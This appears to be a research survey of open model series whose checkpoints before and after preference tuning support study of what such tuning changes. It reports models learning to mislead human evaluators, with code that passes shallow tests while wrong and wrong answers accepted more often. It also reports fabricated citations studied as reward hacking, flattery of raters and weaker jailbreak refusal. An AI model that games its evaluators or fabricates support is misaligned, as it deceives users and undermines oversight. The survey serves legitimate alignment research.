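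The "before" model is public as PKU-Alignment's *alpaca-7b-reproduced*. PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Reward Model* links to the first-round chat model, its reward and cost models, and the preference dataset. PKU-Alignment also hosts a reward model from the third round. In outside work, *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) starts from the Alpaca checkpoint and trains with the first-round reward and cost models. It gives Alpaca's base model as LLaMA 2, but Dai and colleagues give the original LLaMA, which is the correct base for comparison.

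A comparison between Alpaca and Beaver reflects extra imitation as well as optimisation for the raters, because Dai and colleagues kept mixing the SFT examples into reinforcement learning, most heavily in the first round. Many of the prompts were also about safety, and all the conversations had a single turn, so a test of whether Beaver gives way when a user pushes back would be well outside its training.

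### A pair built for the question

Wen and colleagues measured human approval and correctness on the same answers, before and after training, which none of the three projects did. They trained their own models on tasks with known answers. In their story task, the model argued for one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens. Their programming task used competition-style problems, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

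They started from the 7B Llama 2 base model for the stories and a 7B DeepSeek coding model for the programs. After SFT, they ran PPO with three different rewards:

- For the stories, one reward model learned from 8,525 human evaluations of answers and arguments.
- A second, more general reward model for the stories learned from 38,716 comparisons made by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies.
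- For the programs, there was too little human data to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, so a program earned the reward if it passed the benchmark's two easiest tests.

The programming reward matches human judgement fairly well. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators. The evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with actual correctness.

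For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per answer, against three for the stories, and could run the code. On both tasks, evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. Correctness barely changed, but the verdicts changed considerably:

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
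| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the false-positive rate. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that both checkpoints got wrong, so a change in which questions the model could answer cannot explain the rise. Evaluator carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, because evaluators of the programs spent slightly longer on the later model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

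The programs also show how the evaluators went wrong. Faulty programs from the SFT model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After PPO, faulty programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. In one case, the PPO model's program misled an evaluator although it passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the SFT model's faulty program for the same problem.

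The three set-ups don't deserve equal weight. The story experiments used real human judgements in the reward, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found that the training was faulty because the model mostly lacked the text it needed to answer. The programming experiment doesn't depend on the stories, so this fault doesn't affect it, but its reward only simulated human judgements with a pair of automatic tests. Its result is good evidence that optimising against a shallow check makes errors harder for people to catch when they rely on the same kind of check. There is still no clean demonstration of this with a reward learned from human comparisons.

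The comparison with models trained for correctness also has a weakness on the stories. Those models were rewarded only for the chosen answer, not the argument. Their arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often reported being unsure. These models misled people less partly because they had not been trained to persuade.

### What the purpose-built pair gives up

Wen and colleagues could answer a question the released series left open because they controlled the training between the two checkpoints and had an answer key that didn't depend on the evaluators. They could also retrain with a different reward. Someone who downloads Alpaca and Beaver can add evaluators and an answer key, but would have to repeat much of Dai and colleagues' work to retrain with a better reward.

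These small series don't closely reproduce how commercial chatbots are trained. Wen and colleagues' story model learned from 531 SFT examples, about 2% as many as Meta used for Llama 2-Chat, and each model was trained on a single task. The story model also had to argue for its choice every time, which gave it more opportunity to persuade than an ordinary request would. A commercial chatbot trains on many kinds of prompts, including some where accuracy is rewarded directly. That variety could weaken the pressure to persuade, or the model could learn persuasion on some topics and use it on others. The rise of 18 to 24 points in the share of wrong answers that people accepted therefore shouldn't be read as an estimate for any released chatbot.

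Small experimental pipelines also get less scrutiny before anyone relies on them. A developer preparing a product would probably have asked why accuracy on the stories wasn't improving and might have found the missing text.

Researchers could address this by running the same kind of human study on a released series. Beaver's crowdworkers judged the model's own responses, so researchers could write factual questions with known answers, collect replies from Alpaca and Beaver, and give evaluators a few minutes with each. They would need to pay the evaluators but would not need to train a model. The findings would still be limited to a 7B model from 2023.

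### Human comparisons at current scale

None of these series is close to current scale. Pythia's pretraining covered about 300 billion tokens, roughly a twentieth of Olmo 3's, and both Beaver and OpenAssistant build on Meta's first LLaMA models. Llama 2 and Tülu 3 both reach 70B, but Llama 2 has no public SFT checkpoint and Tülu 3 lacks human comparisons. None of the five combines human comparisons, a full set of checkpoints and current scale, though a less prominent release from 2025 or 2026 might.

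Newer work in the Beaver line has moved towards images. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) introduces an open dataset, BeaverTails-V, with separate preference labels for helpfulness and safety, and reports improvements of about 34% in each. Open data like this makes it cheaper to train a new before-and-after pair. Before using the models to study the exploitation of human raters, a researcher would need to find out who made the labels and whether the checkpoint from before preference training is public.

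## Zephyr: a complete small series tuned on AI judgements

Zephyr is a 7B chat model that Hugging Face released in October 2023. Unlike Llama 2, it has a public checkpoint from every stage: a base model, an SFT model trained from it, and a final model trained from the SFT model with DPO. The SFT and DPO data are also public. GPT-4 made all the judgements of responses, with no human judges, which limits what the series can show about human approval.

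### From Mistral 7B to Zephyr

The base model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, came out on 27 September 2023 under a licence that lets anyone modify and republish it (Mistral AI, *Mistral 7B*, 2023). Within weeks, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues added two stages, which they describe in *Zephyr* (2023).

The Zephyr team used UltraChat for SFT, a collection of 1.47 million conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model first trained on the whole collection got capital letters wrong and opened answers with "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalization, filtered out such answers and kept about 200,000 conversations. OpenAI had already tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo with RLHF, so Zephyr's SFT checkpoint, like Vicuna, was trained to imitate a preference-tuned model.

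Tunstall and colleagues used UltraFeedback for DPO. It has 64,000 prompts, each with four responses from various other models. GPT-4 scored every response on criteria such as instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness. Tunstall and colleagues paired the top-rated response with one chosen at random from the other three, as the Tülu 3 team later did. The SFT model wrote none of these responses, so GPT-4 never scored that model's particular mistakes.

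| | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | mistral-7b-sft-beta |
| Produces | mistral-7b-sft-beta | zephyr-7b-beta |
| Data | About 200,000 conversations | Pairs from 64,000 prompts |
| Epochs (passes through the data) | 1 | 3 |
| Examples per update | 512 | 32 |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.0000005 |
| $\beta$ | None | 0.1 |

Hugging Face's *Model Card for Mistral 7B SFT β* confirms that DPO started from this SFT checkpoint. Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) later called the $\beta$ of 0.1 suboptimal, so the released model may understate what DPO could achieve with this data.

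### Testing each stage separately

Tunstall and colleagues also trained variants of Mistral 7B with stages missing or replaced. They tested these variants on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10 over two turns of conversation, and on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 chooses between the variant's answer and one from an older OpenAI model.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (% wins) |
|---|---|---|
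| DPO for one epoch, without SFT | 4.76 | 30.76 |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.65 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the top-rated UltraFeedback responses | 6.19 | 78.54 |
| SFT, then DPO for one epoch | 7.00 | 86.07 |
| SFT, then DPO for three epochs (the released model) | 7.34 | 90.60 |

The model that skipped SFT never properly learned the chat template, and kept printing turn markers after its answers.

The variant with extra SFT is the most useful one for tracing causes because it partly separates the effect of new data from that of a new objective. It trained on the same preferred responses as the DPO variant, but its scores fell while the DPO variant's rose. Training on responses that GPT-4 preferred therefore can't explain the improvement by itself. The improvement also depended on the rejected responses or something else about the DPO objective.

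After one epoch of DPO, the gain was large only on MT-Bench, although Tunstall and colleagues report a large gain on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval score rose by 0.42 points, less than the uncertainty of about 1.2 points on each score. The released model did clearly better on both benchmarks, but GPT-4 had scored the training pairs and also graded the tests, so these gains mostly confirm that DPO worked as intended. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 favours models distilled from it, as well as long answers that may be wrong.

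One of their hand-picked examples shows why that matters. A startup spends $8,000 on software in its first year and half as much in its second. The SFT model gives the total as $16,000, and the DPO model correctly answers $12,000. When asked about a third year at half the previous amount, the DPO model gives a much longer reply than the SFT model. It correctly calculates $2,000 for that year, but then adds $8,000, $4,000 and $2,000 and gets $12,000 instead of $14,000.

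Scores on tests with checkable answers would be a better guide, but those on the two model cards aren't comparable. They appear to come from different versions of a public leaderboard, since only Zephyr's set includes DROP, a reading test. A fair comparison would require running both checkpoints on the same test.

### Calculating what the DPO step rewarded

With the checkpoints from both sides of the DPO step, researchers can calculate which responses the step favoured, without having a reward model. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, gives the formula, which follows from the ideal solution that Rafailov and colleagues derived:

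$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the implicit reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the two $\pi$ terms are the probabilities that the DPO and SFT checkpoints give to that response. $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is infeasible, but it cancels out when we compare two responses to the same prompt.

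To get a response's log-probability, a researcher feeds the prompt and response to a checkpoint and adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. Suppose two replies to one prompt give these invented values:

| | Log-probability, DPO | Log-probability, SFT | Difference × 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | −42 | −45 | 0.3 |
| Reply B | −38 | −36 | −0.2 |

We can't interpret the 0.3 alone, because the constant is missing, and we can't compare it with the value for a reply to another prompt, which has a different constant. Comparing it with reply B's value shows that the DPO step favoured reply A by 0.5, which corresponds to preferring A about 62% of the time under the logistic formula used in preference tuning. The DPO model is still more likely to write reply B, since −38 is higher than −42, so someone with only the final checkpoint could easily conclude that training had favoured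 B.

The replies can come from any source. A researcher could write a flattering reply and a candid reply of similar length to the same message, then check which one the DPO step made relatively more likely.

*RewardBench* used such calculations to predict the better response in thousands of pairs. Zephyr's implicit reward averaged 75.4% accuracy across chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Accuracy fell to 64.5% with the DPO model's probabilities alone, without the SFT checkpoint. With a similar but wrong reference model, the accuracy of DPO models fell to roughly chance. *RM-Bench* (2024), which used a Tülu 2 checkpoint as the reference, also found that accuracy dropped significantly without it. So the calculation needs the exact "before" checkpoint, and another model from the same family is not an adequate substitute.

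In the training log in Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta*, the final average reward on held-out pairs was −4.52 for preferred responses and −8.32 for rejected ones, leaving out the constant. The implicit reward ranked 78% of the pairs correctly but was badly overconfident, since a gap of 3.8 corresponds to a predicted preference of 98%. The held-out loss fell below 0.5 early in training but finished at 0.75, slightly worse than the 0.69 that an untrained copy of the SFT model would score. The order of two rewards is therefore more reliable than the size of the gap between them.

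Both averages are negative, so DPO made even the preferred responses less likely. Their log-probability fell by about 45 on average (−4.52 divided by 0.1), from −254 to −299, while that of the rejected responses fell by about 83. Since a model's probabilities must add up to one, responses outside the pairs became more likely. Researchers can use the implicit reward to rank any two replies they supply, but they still need to sample from the model to find out what it now tends to write.

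*Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024) used the same difference between the two Zephyr models to steer larger models as they wrote. This improved the larger models' scores even when they were already better than Zephyr.

### Two studies, one with the right "before"

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) tested all three checkpoints on transcripts of a guessing game in which one player hints at a secret word without using forbidden words. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Each checkpoint read the transcripts to just before the correct guess and had to supply the word.

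The base model got about 8% right in every dialect. SFT raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. DPO changed little, although it brought a further significant gain for American English. Most of the gap between dialects therefore appeared during SFT, when the model learned to imitate GPT-3.5 Turbo's conversations, before any preference tuning.

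They also found that Zephyr was significantly worse than its base model at answering questions in six of nine languages. The choice of SFT data is a plausible cause, since UltraChat is 99.9% English. OpenChat, which was also built on the Mistral base but trained on more multilingual data, improved in most languages.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether preference tuning makes models less varied in how they understand concepts. They had each model simulate 150 people, and asked each simulated person twice which colour they associated with each of 199 words. If every simulated person draws on the same associations, two people's answers will differ no more than one person's answers do between attempts. In a second task, the models judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third.

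Across five pairs of models, the preference-tuned ones were generally less diverse on both tasks, and no model matched human diversity on the colour task. But the "before" model for Zephyr was Mistral-7B-Instruct, which isn't part of Zephyr's series. *Mistral 7B* (2023) explains that Mistral trained it from the same base on other public instruction data, so the comparison mixes the effect of DPO with the effect of different SFT data. The Tülu 2 pair in the same study does compare two stages of one series, but Murthy and colleagues had to leave its SFT model out of the colour results because it gave too many invalid answers. Their overall finding may well be right, but the Zephyr pair is weak evidence that preference tuning caused the loss of diversity. Repeating the test with mistral-7b-sft-beta as the "before" model would fix this with little extra work.

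### GPT-4's taste and people's taste

A change between mistral-7b-sft-beta and zephyr-7b-beta bears on human approval only if people reward the same things as GPT-4.

AI judgements probably overlap a lot with human ones. OpenAI tuned GPT-4 with RLHF, so its judgements derive partly from those of human raters, and developers use AI judges because they imitate human ratings cheaply. Tunstall and colleagues write that scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval correlate closely with people's ratings.

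*RewardBench* includes a more direct test, on older collections of mostly human comparisons. Zephyr's implicit reward agreed with them only 52.2% of the time, barely above chance. Other DPO models did about as badly, so the low score may come from this way of calculating rewards. Starling-RM-34B, a separate reward model from a project that trained on GPT-4's rankings, reached 71.4%, close to the best models on the list at about 75%. Beaver's crowdworkers agreed with one another between 62% and 69% of the time, though on different data.

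Ryan and colleagues found that a smaller Starling reward model ranked countries much as Americans do. They used it to score answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. Its ranking correlated at 0.93 with a 2017 survey of American adults and at 0.85 with a 2023 survey. The reward model could have picked up these views from pretraining, and they are the views of only one country. The chat model tuned with it didn't adopt the ranking, probably because such questions rarely came up in tuning.

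These results suggest that AI judges capture much of what people prefer on average. For studying how models exploit raters, though, the raters' mistakes matter more than the average. A judge could agree with people on 70% of ordinary pairs and still differ from them on the few where one reply flatters the user or hides an error. GPT-4 and people both tend to prefer long answers, but GPT-4 also favours models distilled from it, and people have no obvious reason to do the same. GPT-4 was also scoring replies to other people's prompts, whereas Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts for Llama 2-Chat, so a reply could flatter the person judging it.

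A rise in flattery across Zephyr's DPO step would therefore be a reason to suspect that human feedback increases flattery too. How strong a reason depends on whether people would make the same choices as GPT-4 on the same pairs. If flattery didn't rise, that would suggest GPT-4's ratings don't increase it in this one recipe, but human ratings still might. Researchers could test how well the result applies to human feedback by having people re-judge a sample of the UltraFeedback pairs, then checking whether they disagree with GPT-4 more often when one reply is sycophantic.

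### Zephyr in 2026

Zephyr is old by current standards. Mistral AI retired Zephyr's base model in March 2025, though anyone can still run the downloaded weights. Nobody outside the company knows what text the base model was pretrained on, so researchers can't check whether a behaviour was already common in that text.

Much of this research now uses newer series. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows post-training in OLMo and Apertus, whose training data is known, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. Researchers still use Zephyr as an extra case with a different base model. *Coopshift* (2026), for example, includes all three checkpoints in a comparison of seven series. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models, still describes the implicit-reward calculation and notes that it needs both the DPO model and its SFT reference.

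*Dr. SoW* (2024) lists eight public models that other researchers tuned from a Zephyr-style SFT checkpoint, each with a different preference-tuning method. Few larger series have such a set. The SFT model won 8.4% of comparisons on a newer version of AlpacaEval, and the tuned models won between 9.8% and 21.4%, with DPO at 15.1%. Researchers can use these checkpoints to test whether a behaviour appears under every method or only under DPO, which they cannot do with the original three.

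## Tülu 3: four published stages on a Llama base

Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) first released in November 2024, adds a reinforcement-learning stage after DPO and comes in sizes up to 405B, whereas Zephyr stops at DPO and exists only at 7B. Lambert and colleagues built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and published a checkpoint from the end of every stage. Outside researchers have used these checkpoints to study fabricated citations, randomness and sycophancy, though the sycophancy results conflict.

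### The release

| Checkpoint | Starts from | Training data at 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base (Meta) | None | Not public |
| SFT | Base | 939,344 prompts with responses |
| DPO | SFT | 271,409 pairs of responses |
| Final (RLVR) | DPO | 29,946 prompts with checkable answers |

All four checkpoints exist at 8B, 70B and 405B. The 70B model trained on a somewhat different set of 334,302 pairs.

Ai2 also released a reward model, which was not used in DPO. The team trained it from the SFT checkpoint on the 8B preference pairs, then used it in the last stage to initialise the value model, which estimates how much reward a response will earn. Researchers can use the reward model to study the preferences in that data.

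Meta, like Mistral, has not published its base model's pretraining data, so outside researchers can search only the data that Ai2 added.

### Where the prompts and pairs came from

Lambert and colleagues started with more than 23 million candidate prompts, nearly 22 million of them from a single mathematics collection. About 36% of the prompts in the final SFT set are mathematics, 15% programming and 12% safety. The set also includes 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-4, and 7,132 from OpenAssistant's volunteers. To get varied new problems, the team asked GPT-4o to write them from the viewpoints of about 250,000 invented personas.

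The team generally kept existing responses written by people or leading models, and used GPT-4o to answer prompts that had no response or only one from a weaker model. Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, like Zephyr's, therefore learned largely by imitating models that had already been through preference tuning.

The Tülu 3 team also removed training prompts that overlapped with their benchmarks. They counted a test question as leaked if more than half of its tokens fell in eight-token runs shared with a single training prompt. Researchers using a new benchmark would have to repeat this search, which they can do because the training data is public.

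Most pairs in the preference stage follow the GPT-4o rating procedure, but the SFT model wrote few of the responses. The team labels only 19,444 pairs (about 7% of the 8B set) "on-policy", meaning that one response came from Tülu 3's SFT model. Most of the remaining pairs compare other models' answers, as all of Zephyr's pairs did.

Another 19,890 of the 8B pairs didn't depend on ratings. The team took an instruction with a testable constraint, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, and had GPT-4o rewrite it with the constraint relaxed. The response to the rewritten prompt became the rejected response to the original one, so these pairs penalise breaking an instruction regardless of how a judge might rate the response.

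The choice of language model as judge had little effect on benchmark scores. DPO models trained on ratings from five different judges had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3. Judges whose ratings lead to similar benchmark scores could still differ in how highly they rate flattery.

### The length-normalised loss

Tülu 3's version of DPO divides each response's change in log-probability by its length in tokens, $|y|$:

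$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\,g_\theta(x,y_w)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\,g_\theta(x,y_l)\right)\right]$$

As before, $g_\theta$ measures how far training has raised a response's log-probability above the reference model's. Suppose training has raised every token's log-probability by 0.01, in a preferred response of 400 tokens and a rejected one of 100. Then $g_\theta$ is 4 for the preferred response and 1 for the rejected one, so in ordinary DPO the preferred response is ahead by 3, although both gained equally per token. Dividing each value by the response's length gives 0.01 for both, so the difference is zero.

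Tülu 3 used a $\beta$ of 5, against Zephyr's 0.1, but dividing by response length reduces its effective weight. The two weights are equal for a response of 50 tokens, and Tülu 3's is ten times smaller for one of 500. Anyone repeating the implicit-reward calculation on Tülu 3 should also divide by length, because the loss compared length-normalized values.

Lambert and colleagues chose this loss after trying several methods on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's preference dataset, starting from an early SFT checkpoint that averaged 55.7 on their benchmarks. Ordinary DPO with Zephyr's settings scored 55.2. The length-normalised version scored between 46.8 and 57.3, depending on $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, so training the same model on the same preferences could lower its average by 8.9 points or raise it by 1.6. The public DPO checkpoint was trained with settings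 that worked well on benchmarks, and other settings might have produced quite different amounts of flattery or fabrication.

### What the last stage rewards

The RLVR prompts consist of 7,473 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, 7,500 competition problems from MATH, and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a program can check. For GSM8K, the program compares the last number in the response with the answer, so a response with faulty reasoning still earns the full reward if that number is right. Training used PPO with a KL penalty, and a response that never finished lost 10 points.

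This reward doesn't favour flattery or citations, so a change in either would be a side effect. Any such change is probably small at 70B, because the KL divergence from the DPO model stayed well below 1 throughout the run and the average benchmark score didn't change.

### Scores at each stage

| Test | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 8B final | 70B SFT | 70B DPO | 70B final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
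| AlpacaEval 2 (judged answers) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 | 55.7 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

DPO's largest gains were on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers. On PopQA, which tests recall of little-known facts, the score stayed flat at 8B and fell slightly at 70B. These results are roughly what we'd expect if the preference stage improved the appeal of answers more than the knowledge in them. But appeal can't explain the 10.5-point rise on MATH at 8B, since those answers are checkable. DPO raised MATH scores far more than the RLVR stage did, even though RLVR trained directly on MATH problems.

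The fall in safety came mostly from jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to break its rules. On one set of these, the 8B model's refusal rate fell from 88.3% after SFT to 69.7% after DPO and 62.0% in the final checkpoint. On XSTest, which mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that resemble them, accuracy rose from 90.4% to 93.3%. Users of Llama 2-Chat had blamed RLHF for its excessive caution. In Tülu 3, preference tuning made the model refuse fewer jailbreaks, which makes Llama 2-Chat's SFT data a more plausible cause, but the two recipes differ too much to be sure.

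### Fabricated citations

A fabricated citation makes an answer look better supported than it is, and a rater has to look up the source to notice. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Zain Naboulsi tests whether post-training encourages models to fabricate citations. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the stand-in would be whether an answer looks sourced.

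Naboulsi wrote 900 questions on US federal case law, academic literature and medicine, and froze them before querying any model. In each field, 100 questions concern well-known works, 100 concern real but rarely cited ones, and 100 have no correct citation at all. The twelve checkpoints are the four stages of Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B, another Ai2 model. Each answered every question under four prompts:

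- a neutral prompt that only asked the question;
- one that asked for at least two academic citations;
- one that said admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation;
- one that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources.

This produced 43,200 answers. A program searched for each citation in scholarly and legal databases, and a language model with web access examined any that this search couldn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fake, so answers with no citations did not count as fabricated.

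Naboulsi had registered the hypotheses and statistical models in advance. The main prediction about training stages was that if training had rewarded invention, fabrication would rise most steeply for rarely cited works, which a model is unlikely to remember. Fabrication instead rose at a similar rate for rarely cited and well-known works, with an odds ratio between the two slopes of 1.09 per stage (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21). With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the registered size. Naboulsi then added three more checkpoints, which raised that chance to 83% and moved the estimate to 0.93, slightly against the prediction.

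The odds of a fabricated answer were 10 times as high after SFT as in the base models. They were 17 times as high after DPO and remained at that level after the final stage. On a logarithmic scale, SFT accounts for about 81% of the total rise. DPO multiplied the odds by a further 1.7. The intervals around these estimates are wide.

Much of the rise reflects how often the models cite anything at all:

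| Answers with at least one citation | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21.3% | 18.7% | 5.3% |
| SFT | 61.5% | 66.6% | 54.9% |
| DPO | 79.8% | 84.1% | 76.1% |
| Final | 80.3% | 84.2% | 76.3% |

The base models rarely cite anything, so their low rates of fabricated citations are not evidence that they avoid fabrication. The number of citations also affects the comparison between SFT and DPO, because DPO raised citations per answer by more than half in all three series. If each citation had a hypothetical, independent 40% chance of being fake, an answer with one citation would count as fabricated 40% of the time and an answer with two 64% of the time. DPO could therefore have raised the measured rate without making individual citations less reliable.

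Most of the rise occurs during SFT, so Tülu 3's own preference stage is probably not the main cause of the problem. Preference training could still have contributed indirectly, because the SFT model may have learned citing habits from the preference-tuned models it imitated.

### What happens when the user asks for sources

The study's strongest result comes from changing only the prompt. When the prompt asked for citations, the share of fabricated answers from post-trained checkpoints rose from 34.2% to 73.7%. Among base models it fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, mostly because they stopped citing. When the prompt asked for a long answer instead, the post-trained share was 45.5%, so length alone can't explain the rise.

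Naboulsi grants that ordinary instruction-following could produce fake citations. Even without a reward for looking scholarly, a model trained to follow instructions will supply two citations when asked for two, and some will be fake if it can't look anything up. The results fit this explanation, since only 31.9% of answers contained a citation when the prompt permitted uncertainty, compared with 67.7% under the neutral prompt.

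The fall among base models may not be general either. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, one of the three checkpoints added later, had a fabrication rate that rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, much like a post-trained model's. Naboulsi doesn't know why, though instruction data in its base training could explain it.

To test whether a careless judge would reward the behaviour, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, such as their number and format. It scored the final OLMo 2 model's answers above the base model's 85.8% of the time, but only 51.6% of the time when both answers had the same number of citations, so the gap came almost entirely from the number of citations. This shows that a reward for citing would favour the later checkpoints, but not that Tülu 3's training contained such a reward. Researchers could check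 that directly by counting real and fake citations in the preferred and rejected responses of Ai2's public preference pairs.

The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Naboulsi alone labelled the citations used to test the automatic checks. In a sample of 150, the checks caught 78% of the fakes, and 78% of the citations they flagged were fake. A hand check also found that 8 of 20 citations confirmed by the databases were fake, so Naboulsi had the language model re-examine 6,852 more. Without that correction, the rise among post-trained checkpoints is from 31.7% to 57.2%. Partway through the work, the language model became more likely to label citations fake, though Naboulsi found no sign that this affected some training stages more than others.

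A simple classifier trained on the final 8B model's internal activations distinguished the model's fake citations from its real ones fairly well, scoring 0.886 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on general true and false statements scored 0.434 on the same task. The activations carry information related to fabrication, but this doesn't show that the model represents a citation as fake. Running the same test on the SFT and DPO checkpoints would show whether this information was present before preference tuning.

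### Randomness and creativity

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares all four Tülu 3 stages at 8B and 70B, along with Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct. It uses tasks that have no single best answer and reward a model for being hard to predict.

When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favoured 7. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have amplified an existing bias. Among the post-trained models, the SFT checkpoints came closest to choosing each number equally often.

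When asked for ten random numbers in a row, chosen from eleven, the post-trained 70B Tülu 3 models used the numbers more evenly than the base model did because they avoided repeats. Only about one in 650 truly random sequences of this kind has no repeats, yet this was the most common outcome for every post-trained model. The base models' sequences most often had three repeats, as random ones do.

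In two games, each model played against a program that could see the probabilities of its next move. In rock-paper-scissors, the program played whatever would beat the most likely move. In hide-and-seek, it searched the most likely hiding place. The scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

| | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
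|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Final | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

SFT and DPO both made the models easier to predict, but the size of each stage's effect depended on the game. SFT had a larger effect than DPO in hide-and-seek at both model sizes, while DPO had about twice the effect of SFT in rock-paper-scissors. RLVR added little in most cases. A study using only one of these games could have been misleading about which stage makes a model predictable.

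The drop from base to SFT is also the least reliable of these comparisons. West and Potts prompted the post-trained models in their chat template and the base models in plain text, sometimes with different wording, so some of the drop could come from the difference in prompts. The three Tülu 3 checkpoints after the base share a template, so the further drop at DPO is better evidence that training had an effect.

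In a creativity study, people compared four-line poems by the 70B base model, the final Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct, with five poems per model on each of four topics. The base model wrote the poem ranked most original on all four topics, but never the one ranked most pleasant. People's overall preferences had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, so training on such preferences would do little to reward originality. But the ratings used to train Tülu 3 came from GPT-4o, not people. The study also had no poems from the SFT and DPO checkpoints, so we can't tell when the originality was lost.

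### Representation geometry and repeated attempts

In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied how the model's internal representations change during each stage. They used Tülu 3.1, a later 8B version whose reinforcement learning starts from the Tülu 3 DPO checkpoint.

A language model turns each text into a long vector of numbers before predicting the next token. Li and colleagues collected these vectors for many texts and measured how many directions they vary in, using the effective rank:

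$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of total variance along direction $i$. The effective rank is 2 if two directions share the variance equally, and about 1.4 if one has 90% and the other 10%.

The effective rank rose throughout SFT and DPO, then fell throughout RLVR. To test whether the fall affected behaviour, Li and colleagues measured the models' pass@k, the chance of getting at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts, on competition mathematics problems from AMC-23. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model scored higher than its DPO starting point at 16 attempts but lower at 256.

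Such a reversal can happen when training makes common solutions more likely and rare ones less likely. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts and a 92% chance in 256. If RLVR reduces that 1% to zero, the loss is small at 16 attempts, where gains on easier problems can outweigh it, but large at 256.

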